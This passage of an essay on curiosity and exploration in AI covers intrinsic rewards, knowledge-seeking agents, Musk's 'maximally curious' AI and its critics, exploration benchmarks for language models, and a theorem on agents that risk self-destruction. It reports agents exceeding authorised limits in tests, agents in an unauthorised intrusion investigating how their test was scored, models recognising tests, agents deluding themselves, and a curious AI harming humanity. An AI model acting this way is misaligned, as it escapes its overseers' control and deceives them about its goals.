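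A longer comment on Soares's post argues that developers don't need to add a drive for curiosity, because a learning system will acquire curious behaviour wherever that behaviour earns enough reward. For this to happen, the environment must contain something new, but enough must stay the same for some of what the agent learns to remain useful. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and last long enough to gain back what it gave up to learn it. The commenter expects no curiosity to emerge if any of these conditions is missing. Agents that pool their experience may need very little curiosity. An agent trained this way could explore almost perfectly and look curious to an observer without valuing information for its own sake.

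### Rewards for surprise

Developers have already tried to make AI systems curious by rewarding them during training for novelty or for learning itself. This "intrinsic reward" is either added to the reward for the task or replaces it. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an influential version.

A common method gives the agent a model that predicts what it will observe after each action. The agent then receives a reward for the model's mistakes:

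Total reward = task reward + *b* × prediction error

The number *b* sets how much surprise counts relative to the task. The model keeps learning from what the agent observes, so its predictions about familiar places improve and the reward for visiting them shrinks. The agent does better by going where the model still predicts badly.

This helps most when rewards for the task are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring a single point. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. The Atari-playing system that DeepMind published in 2015 beat people at many games but scored zero at this one.

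Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI made a large advance on the game in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). Their method uses two neural networks that both receive the game's screen. The target network has random settings that never change, so it always turns the same screen into the same list of meaningless numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce these lists. Its error shrinks for screens like those it has trained on but stays high for unfamiliar ones, so the agent receives the error as a reward for novelty.

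The agent built by Burda and colleagues averaged about 8,150 points, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player, and occasionally completed the first level. They believed it was the first to beat the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it also kept putting itself in danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that dangerous moments are hard to reach and survive, so the agent had seen few of them and they stayed more novel than safe ones.

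A reward for surprise can also lead an AI to avoid danger. The writer Janelle Shane, quoted in Isegoria's *Thoughtful curiosity builds knowledge, and knowledge builds thoughtful curiosity*, observes that a curious game-playing AI learns to avoid fireballs and pits because it sees the same boring death sequence every time it hits one. But it has to die many times to learn this, so an AI with only one deep-sea vehicle couldn't learn to avoid losing it in the same way.

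### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a maze contains a television showing random static. No model can predict the next picture, so the error never shrinks, and the agent can collect more reward by watching the screen than by exploring the maze.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the goal far more slowly than they did without the television, though some eventually succeeded. A similar agent in charge of a real expedition might get more reward from the static in a radio receiver than from anything in an ocean trench.

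Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because the predictor network has to reproduce a fixed response to the current screen rather than predict a random event. But a television that kept showing new pictures could still keep the agent watching, because each picture would be unfamiliar.

In 2004, Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning how quickly the agent's predictions improve. Static is as unpredictable after a thousand hours as it was at the start, so watching it brings no reward. A subject the agent has just begun to understand may bring a lot. Human curiosity may work somewhat similarly. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* reports that people often want to learn more about things they already know a little about.

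Researchers have since applied intrinsic rewards to language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but a model may settle too early on one method. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave a model one bonus for answers it had rated as improbable and another where several estimates of the likely reward disagreed. The bonuses raised scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about 3 points over standard training.

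In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), Jens Tuyls and colleagues gave a language model a bonus for answers that differed from one another in the model's internal representations. On the 2024 AIME, a model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a model with standard training did with 256.

These experiments support the commenter's expectation that developers will reward curiosity because it speeds up learning. But the bonuses reward varied attempts at a mathematics problem, not gathering new data from the world, and better scores don't show that the model wants novelty for its own sake after training.

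### Agents that want only to know

Theorists have also studied knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn about their environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two such agents, one entropy-seeking and one information-seeking. Each agent considers many hypotheses about its environment and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *w*(*h*). It combines the hypotheses into a single prediction P(*e* | *a*), the probability of observing *e* after taking action *a*.

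The entropy-seeking agent wants observations that it finds hard to predict. For a single step, it chooses the action with the highest entropy:

Entropy of *a* = − Σ over *e* of P(*e* | *a*) × log P(*e* | *a*)

The information-seeking agent wants observations that change its mind about which hypothesis is true. It chooses the action with the highest expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence between its probabilities after the observation and before it:

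Expected information gain of *a* = Σ over *e* of P(*e* | *a*) × Σ over *h* of *w*(*h* | *a*, *e*) × log [*w*(*h* | *a*, *e*) / *w*(*h*)]

An agent that plans further ahead maximises the total over its lifetime. The two quantities are closely related, and a little algebra turns the second formula into this one:

Expected information gain = entropy − average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis

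The quantity on the far right is noise, unpredictability that learning about the environment can't remove. Unlike the entropy-seeking agent, the information-seeking agent subtracts it.

Suppose an agent can open a box containing a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. It can also toss a coin that it knows to be fair, or a doubtful coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The table gives the quantities in bits.

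| Action | Entropy | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box for the first time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the box again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss the doubtful coin for the first time | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The entropy-seeking agent is at first indifferent between the box and the fair coin. After opening the box, it can toss the fair coin forever and receive a full bit of entropy each time. The information-seeking agent never has a reason to toss the coin it already knows is fair. It opens the box and then tosses the doubtful coin. A single tail proves that this coin is also fair, which leaves the agent nothing more to learn. If the tosses keep landing heads, the agent becomes increasingly certain that the coin has two heads.

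John Aslanides compared such agents on a 10-by-10 grid in *AIXIjs*. When he added a source of noise, two entropy-seeking agents got stuck on it and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. On a grid with a single dispenser that gave out reward at random, three times in four, the entropy-seeking agents collected considerably more reward than a Bayesian agent that was trying to collect it. Aslanides had no good explanation for the Bayesian agent's low score. The entropy-seeking agents may have scored high because the dispenser's randomness was itself a source of noise, which gave them a reason to stay beside it.

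An information-seeking agent can still spend a long time studying noise before recognising it as noise. If it gives some probability to a hidden message in the static, it has a reason to keep listening until that hypothesis becomes very unlikely. But if it starts with a finite list of hypotheses, the total information it can expect to gain is limited. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits over its whole life, because 10 bits are enough to identify the true one. It would eventually run out of things to learn, unless its list were so long and detailed that it never finished.

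These agents also suggest a reason to give an AI with other goals a drive to learn. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior beliefs, whereas knowledge-seeking agents eventually learn their environments perfectly. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent combines the two designs. It normally pursues reward as AIXI does, but temporarily switches to seeking information whenever it expects to learn enough. In the long run, the value of its actions comes close to the best possible on average, but this result applies to an idealised model. For knowledge-seeking agents with finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter proved that a program could get closer and closer to a nearly optimal plan, but nobody running it would know when it was close enough.

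### Real and faked observations

An agent that wants knowledge might deceive itself instead of exploring. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this danger in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by imagining a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, an agent with some other goal would show itself that it had succeeded, and an agent that wanted to predict well would make its observations easy to predict.

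The knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box this way. If it wrote the program that produced its observations, it could predict them, so it would learn nothing from them. While watching them, it would also miss observations of the real environment that could teach it something. Ring and Orseau concluded that this was the only agent they compared that behaved entirely as expected. If this argument is right, an AI that wanted knowledge would rather observe a real ocean than a film it had made of one.

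The argument depends on idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which can't be surprised by the result of a calculation. Real systems can be surprised this way, and Byrnes worries that an AI driven only by curiosity might spend eternity running Rule 110. Rule 110 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and it produces very complicated patterns. The AI could keep finding deeper regularities in these patterns while ignoring the physical universe. Or it could study the shapes of clouds and take no interest in people or technology.

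He therefore expects that an AI would also need a drive to pay attention to particular things, such as human language, at least early in training. He points to evidence that newborn babies have a built-in mechanism that draws their attention to faces. So even an AI that wanted discovery above everything else might have no interest in a dangerous voyage. Its choice would depend on which discoveries it wanted and whether it could make them more easily without leaving its computer.

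### Musk's maximally curious AI

In July 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He said xAI, the AI company he had recently founded, should build an AI that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because he thought a universe with people in it is much more interesting than one without them. He also said that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars.

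Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI taught to be good might become the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi.

Scott Alexander argues against the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's discomfort about building one group's values into an AI, and would welcome an AI that had understanding the universe as one of its goals. But he thinks nobody could currently build a maximally curious AI, and that building one would be a disaster.

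Being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment. Alexander observes that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It could also lose interest. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, he writes, and once they knew, they went back to less pleasant experiments.

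In Musk's defence, a human society, unlike a colony of rats, keeps producing new inventions, languages and ideas, so an AI might take far longer to run out of things to learn from it. But Musk compares a world with humans to the same world without them. A maximally curious AI would compare humanity with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy.

Alexander predicts that a curious AI would scan all humans, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then move on to other subjects, and might take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Soares also argues, in a footnote to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. He and Yudkowsky apply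 the point to xAI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, arguing that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal because happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

These replies seem right about an AI that wants only to discover as much as possible. Musk's reasoning still gives such an AI a reason to delay killing everyone, or at least to record a great deal first. Killing everyone is irreversible, so the AI would risk losing whatever it hadn't yet learned about people. But this reason lasts only while living people are the best available source of what the AI wants to know, and it doesn't require them to be free or happy.

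Such an AI would also be difficult to build. Alexander imagines developers rewarding an AI for everything it does that looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons, and passes every test of curiosity. The developers still can't tell which goal it has learned, because many goals would lead to the same behaviour.

An AI that wanted discovery for its own sake might want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it was studying. Or it might value complexity as information theory measures it. Random noise is more complex than humans by that measure, so the AI might want to replace humans with noise.

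The preference for noise is the noisy television flaw in a much more powerful system. An information-seeking agent wouldn't have this flaw, but Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar one, because something that people would find very boring satisfies them extremely well. The patterns of Rule 110 might be an example for a system with limited computing power.

Alexander says every AI developer has trouble giving a system exactly the goal they intend. He thinks a goal of curiosity makes this harder, partly because developers would get less practice. They can test whether present systems follow instructions by giving them office work, but a maximally curious system isn't obviously useful in an office. He also finds little evidence for the Waluigi effect, the idea that training an AI toward a goal can flip it to the opposite one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard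 to oppose Nazism, and he has never seen this turn it into a Nazi. If the effect were real, he says, a maximally curious AI could also flip and come to prefer boring moon rocks to interesting humans.

He recommends building AIs that follow orders first. Musk could then order one to be as curious as possible, and if it began to dissect people, he could order it to stop. An AI whose only goal was discovery would have no reason of its own to obey, because it would learn less if it stopped.

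## How do present AI systems explore?

Researchers test how language models explore mostly through small games in which a model has to find out how something works before it can do well. Models explored badly in the early tests, but by late 2026 the best ones could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. In nearly all the experiments, researchers tell the model to win, so the results are better evidence of how well it can explore than of whether it would choose to.

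### Stuck on the wrong button

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a point 60 per cent of the time, and the other four did so 40 per cent of the time. The models weren't told which button was best, and they received only the result of the one they pressed. Most runs lasted 100 rounds.

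An obvious strategy, trying each button once and then always pressing the one with the best average so far, can make the player abandon the best button after a single press. This happens if the best button gives no reward on its first press and another button does. The best button's average is then zero, while the other button's average stays above zero however often it fails afterwards, so the player never goes back. With these odds, this happens about 35 per cent of the time.

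GPT-4 often made a similar mistake. When it had only a plain description of the task and a list of past results, it permanently stopped pressing the best button in more than 60 per cent of the 500-round runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a ready-made summary of how often it had pressed each button and each button's average reward. It failed without the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't test people, but this version of GPT-4 collected about as much reward as a standard bandit algorithm.

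*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on similar problems. With 10 buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65 per cent. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent.

The models' written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but in 64 per cent of those cases they pressed the button that had done best so far instead of following that reasoning. Schmied and colleagues then trained the models further by reinforcement learning. After this, the models explored more and acted on their own reasoning more often, though they still didn't explore as well as they could have. The basic version of this training rewarded points in the game and penalised invalid answers,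 with no bonus for novelty. This fits the suggestion, from a comment on Soares's post, that a learning system will acquire curious behaviour wherever it earns enough reward.

### Little Alchemy

Bandit problems leave little room for imagination, because a player has no reason to prefer one untried button to another. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) instead used the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines elements in pairs to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. Only about 1.3 per cent of the possible combinations make anything, so a player does much better by thinking about what the elements mean than by trying pairs at random.

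In 500 attempts, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 9 elements, the large version found 25, and OpenAI's GPT-4o found 35. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177. The average for 29,493 human players was 42.

This comparison probably favors the models. Nine in ten players stopped before making 500 attempts, and the average player made only about 160. People would presumably have found more if they had kept going, so the comparison may understate how far GPT-4o was behind them and overstate how far o1 was ahead.

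Pan and colleagues also looked at how players chose elements. One strategy is to use elements they have rarely tried. Another is to prefer elements that open up many further combinations, which Pan and colleagues call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People and o1 used both strategies, but the other models relied almost entirely on the first. Making their choices more random reduced repetition, though most of the new pairs they tried made nothing.

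The title's claim that models "think too fast" comes from measurements inside the large Llama model. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Signals related to how rarely the model had used an element, and to its eventual choice, were strongest in the first two layers, while those related to empowerment were strongest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model chooses before it has worked out which elements would allow the most further combinations. The success of o1 fits this explanation, but o1 is a single model that differs from the others in many ways, and the researchers couldn't inspect its layers.

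### Decoys

Extra reasoning didn't always help later models. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a problem. Each problem also contained decoys, which are easy to find and look good but are far from the best. In one task, the model names a point between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has many moderate peaks and a single high, narrow one. In another, the model follows the branches of a tree. Some branches offer fairly high rewards early but then barely improve, while others start low and climb steadily. The third task is a hidden logic puzzle in which one combination of settings is worth many points.

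JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. All ten model versions did worse than the programs on every task. On the curve, the program uses four-fifths of its queries on points scattered across the whole range, and the rest close to the best point it has found. On the tree, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the maximum reward with 36 queries, compared with 94 per cent for the program. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77 per cent and the program 97 per cent.

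More capable models weren't reliably better explorers. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B reached 95 per cent on the tree with 60 queries, well ahead of GPT-5. With 36 queries on the curve, GPT-5 mini reached 85 per cent without its reasoning mode and 61 per cent with it. JafariRaviz and colleagues didn't test the full GPT-5 in reasoning mode, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The models did better when the researchers divided the same number of queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that, for these tasks, dividing the queries can't improve on the best strategy for a single run, so the improvement shows that the models were far from that strategy. The models also did better when their query history was periodically replaced with a summary.

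Two other papers found similar weaknesses in more practical settings. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated household chores, science experiments and crafting. It reports that current models explore poorly and that training agents specifically to explore improved their performance. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), an agent had to search for the item that somebody was referring to in a conversation. Among the stronger models, 70 to 92 per cent of failures happened because the agent never came across the right item. When the agent did come across the item, it chose correctly about nine times in ten. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, mainly because it searched more widely and for longer.

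### Games without instructions

Models have improved most visibly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a square or undo the last move. The games have no instructions, words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things and watching what changes. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

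The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a score that depends on how few actions a player needs, including those spent on exploring. For each level, leaving aside a small bonus for beating the human figure:

Score = (actions a typical successful human needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people finished each game, not that everyone did.

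The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A model that matched people on the first of a game's five levels and then got stuck would score nearly 7 per cent for that game, so Opus 4.6 was doing very badly from the start. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a much simpler program that explores systematically by keeping a map of the screens it has reached. Without any training, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in an earlier preview of the benchmark, far more than agents built on leading language models.

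Then scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 per cent for that model in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 or 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's new model, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each action, the model loses all its reasoning except the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts when the record grows too long.

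The Decoder reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled scores to preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history. Many news reports later compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses.

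The newest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on results that the foundation released in December.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
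| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The gap between the two harnesses suggests that part of what looks like poor exploration is poor memory. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Summaries had also helped GPT-4 in the five-button task and the models in *Failing to Explore*. A player gains little from an experiment if it can't keep track of the result. But the models have also improved, since scores on the Standard harness rose from 0.50 to 81.2 per cent in nine months.

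With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

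These results are strong evidence that present models can learn unfamiliar rules by experiment, but they don't show that a model could do the same on the ocean floor. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite way to win, and nothing changes while the model is thinking.

### Able or willing?

ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about whether a model would explore if it didn't have to. The models get no instructions for the individual games, but their prompt includes the line "Your goal is to win", and they can't win without exploring. The prompts in the bandit and decoy experiments also included instructions to get as much reward as possible.

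The scoring in ARC-AGI-3 penalises exploration that doesn't help to finish a level. If a person needs 20 actions to finish a level, a model that also uses 20 gets full marks, but one that uses another 20 to find out what an irrelevant object does gets 25 per cent. So a model that explored for its own sake would score lower than an equally able model that didn't. Astra uses few actions, as one would expect of an agent that seeks information only when it is useful, but training that rewards efficiency could also explain this.

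Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model that explores poorly may be unable or unwilling to do better. GPT-4 needed both a hint and a summary of its results before it explored well, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. The Gemma models could describe the right method but didn't follow it. This is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to explore, because a language model can learn to write sound advice about bandit problems without learning to act on it.

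A better test of willingness would make exploring easy and vary how much reward the model must give up to do it. In the game with two levers, a model that understood the odds but still tried the right-hand lever on the last pull would be giving up expected reward for knowledge it could never use. By changing the left-hand lever's reward, researchers could estimate how much the model valued that knowledge.

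OpenAI has measured a different kind of willingness by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond what it had authorised them to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is much better than Sol at learning unfamiliar games, so a model can be better at exploring and still be less likely to exceed its limits, at least in this test. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and a model might exceed its limits to finish a task rather than out of curiosity.

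### What the models stand to lose

AI systems lose very little by exploring in most of these experiments. Pressing a worse button in the bandit problem loses a fifth of a point on average. A failed combination in *Little Alchemy 2* uses up one attempt, and a wasted query on the hidden curve leaves one fewer query for later.

ARC-AGI-3 comes somewhat closer to real danger, because the player has a limited number of lives in at least one game. But the foundation combines data, time, computation and risk into a single measure, the number of actions taken. It argues that a player who takes fewer actions also faces fewer hazards. That is often true, but a reckless player and a careful one could finish in the same number of actions and get the same score. Some games also let the player undo a move, whereas the loss of a submersible can't be undone.

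None of these experiments makes a model risk a loss that would outlast the game, and few studies of exploration in language models seem to do so. Even a pretend risk would be informative. Researchers could tell a model that the right-hand lever might wreck the machine, then raise the stated chance from 1 to 20 per cent to see when the model stops trying it. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 should stop at about 5 per cent. People could play the same game for a direct comparison.

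The results would still need careful interpretation, because a model loses nothing real when it loses imaginary coins, and it may recognise the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A model might be more cautious in a game it recognised as a test than it would be elsewhere, or it might take risks in a game that it would refuse to take with real equipment.

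### Curiosity or the score?

Events outside planned experiments avoid some of these problems but are much harder to interpret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents involved in an unauthorised intrusion seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

This could be curiosity, but an agent that cared only about its score would also want to know how the scoring worked, because that might help it score higher. We can't tell from this incident which explanation is right.

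Researchers would need to repeat the situation with one change, which could be telling the agents that their scores were already final, so that learning about the scoring could no longer raise them. Agents that believed this and cared only about their scores should then lose interest. But agents that kept investigating wouldn't necessarily be curious, because training might have given them a habit of investigating anything connected with scores. To check for that, researchers could also give the agents an equally mysterious program that had nothing to do with the test. An agent that investigated only the scoring would probably be acting out of habit, while one that investigated both would be better evidence of curiosity.

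## Would an AI risk its own destruction to learn something?

An AI exploring the real world could lose the computers it runs on and never learn anything more, whereas a model that loses all its lives in a computer game can start again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that some agents can't stop exploring even when the danger outweighs the likely benefit, which is when we might expect a highly capable AI to stop. If an agent is guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any computable environment, then in all but the most generous environments it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to be destroyed.

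The agent doesn't have to be curious for this to happen, because the guarantee itself requires a dangerous amount of exploring.

### Optimal in the end

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment has to explore before it can act optimally. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) therefore defines two standards that concern only the long run. Both compare the value of the agent's policy with that of the best possible policy. A policy's value is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every future step.

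Shortfall = value of the best policy from the agent's present position − value of the agent's own policy from there

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero.

Suppose one lever pays a coin two-thirds of the time and another one-third of the time. A weakly optimal agent could pull the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, because these pulls make up a shrinking fraction of the total. A strongly optimal agent couldn't plan such pulls, because the shortfall would be the same each time. Its probability of pulling the worse lever has to fall towards zero, but if it falls slowly enough, the agent may still pull that lever infinitely often, at random moments.

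Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent that never acts at random can't meet the strong standard, at least with any ordinary way of discounting. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent called Inq that sometimes acts at random and meets the standard.

Both standards are lenient about traps. Once an agent is in a trap, even the best policy can achieve nothing, so the agent's shortfall is zero. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent would count as optimal even if it walked into a "hell" that it could never leave. A stricter standard would compare the agent with what was possible at the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed for such a standard fall into traps if there are any. Cohen and colleagues showed that even the lenient standards lead to the agent's destruction.

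### Why the agent must try everything

The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent may sometimes get perfect reward, but it can't get nearly perfect reward forever. If it could, it might safely stop exploring, because nothing else could be much better.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent can press a red button at any time, but presses it three times and then never again. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth press, after which every reward is perfect forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, because they differ only after a press it never makes, so it behaves the same way in both.

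In the second environment, the best policy is to press the button immediately, which has a value of 1. The agent's policy never reaches the perfect rewards, so its value stays below 1 by some margin and its shortfall doesn't go to zero. Because the second environment is computable, this contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal in every computable environment. The agent must therefore press the button a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later press.

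The button could stand for any course of action, however long, that a computer program can specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" Lemma.

Some of the things the agent tries may be deadly. Suppose that opening a certain valve on a submersible always has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving *n* attempts is then at most:

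(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

The agent's chance of surviving is about 37 per cent after it opens the valve 1,000 times and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 times. If it never stops opening the valve, that chance falls towards zero.

The only other possibility is that, after some time, the agent never again has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring about its own destruction with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway. But a person or an autopilot that lost this ability would lose many ordinary abilities too. They note that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction, as mental hospitals recognise.

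An agent that tries everything will not stay safe just by moving into a well-protected bunker, because it will also try leaving the bunker and switching off its defences. The bunker could protect it forever only if the agent couldn't do these things, and an agent that limited would be safe but partly helpless.

The theorem for weakly optimal agents is nearly the same, except that the dangerous situation has to make up a lasting fraction of the agent's time. Both theorems apply to any event, not just destruction. The event will either happen or go out of reach, so an agent that could always paint its laboratory blue would eventually do so. The agent's destruction would be a side effect of exploring so thoroughly.

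### What follows for a real AI

The theorem shows that an agent can't have both a guarantee of eventual optimality and lasting safety. This doesn't imply that a highly capable AI would destroy itself, because developers could do without the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't establish when an agent would be destroyed, and one could explore so rarely that it would probably last a billion years.

In any case, a program that makes no random choices cannot have the guarantee, or even weak optimality. To show this, Lattimore and Hutter imagine an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program. The environment uses the copy to predict the agent's next action, then gives no reward for that action and full reward for any other. The agent never gets any reward, although a different action would have earned full reward at every step. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access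 to randomness could achieve weak optimality.

The guarantee is so demanding because it covers absurd environments as well as plausible ones. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

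A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, made the similar objection that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they can do well without trying everything. Michael Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this. He also argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between risking destruction and giving up knowledge, which may include better ways of acting. Slowing down science in certain dangerous areas would be one way to choose safety.

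Cohen's reply seems right, but the choice he describes is much less extreme than the one in the theorem. An AI that knew some physics could dismiss most of the absurd possibilities and take only risks that seemed worthwhile. It might then survive for a very long time and still learn a great deal.

The theorem matters more for judging how far we can trust research on exploration. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption is called ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues warn that a method designed under it may fail catastrophically in the real world, where some harm is irreversible.

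### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to try everything, because it can decide that a possibility is too unlikely to be worth testing. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe lever always pays 0.5, while a second lever pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 on every pull from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second lever never paying, 1/4 to its paying from step 0, 1/12 from step 1, 1/24 from step 2, and so on.

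With a discount factor of 0.9, always pulling the safe lever has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent tests the second lever once, at step 0, and then stays with it if it pays. One time in four it gets perfect reward from then on. Otherwise it gets nothing at step 0 and 0.5 at every later step. The value of this plan is:

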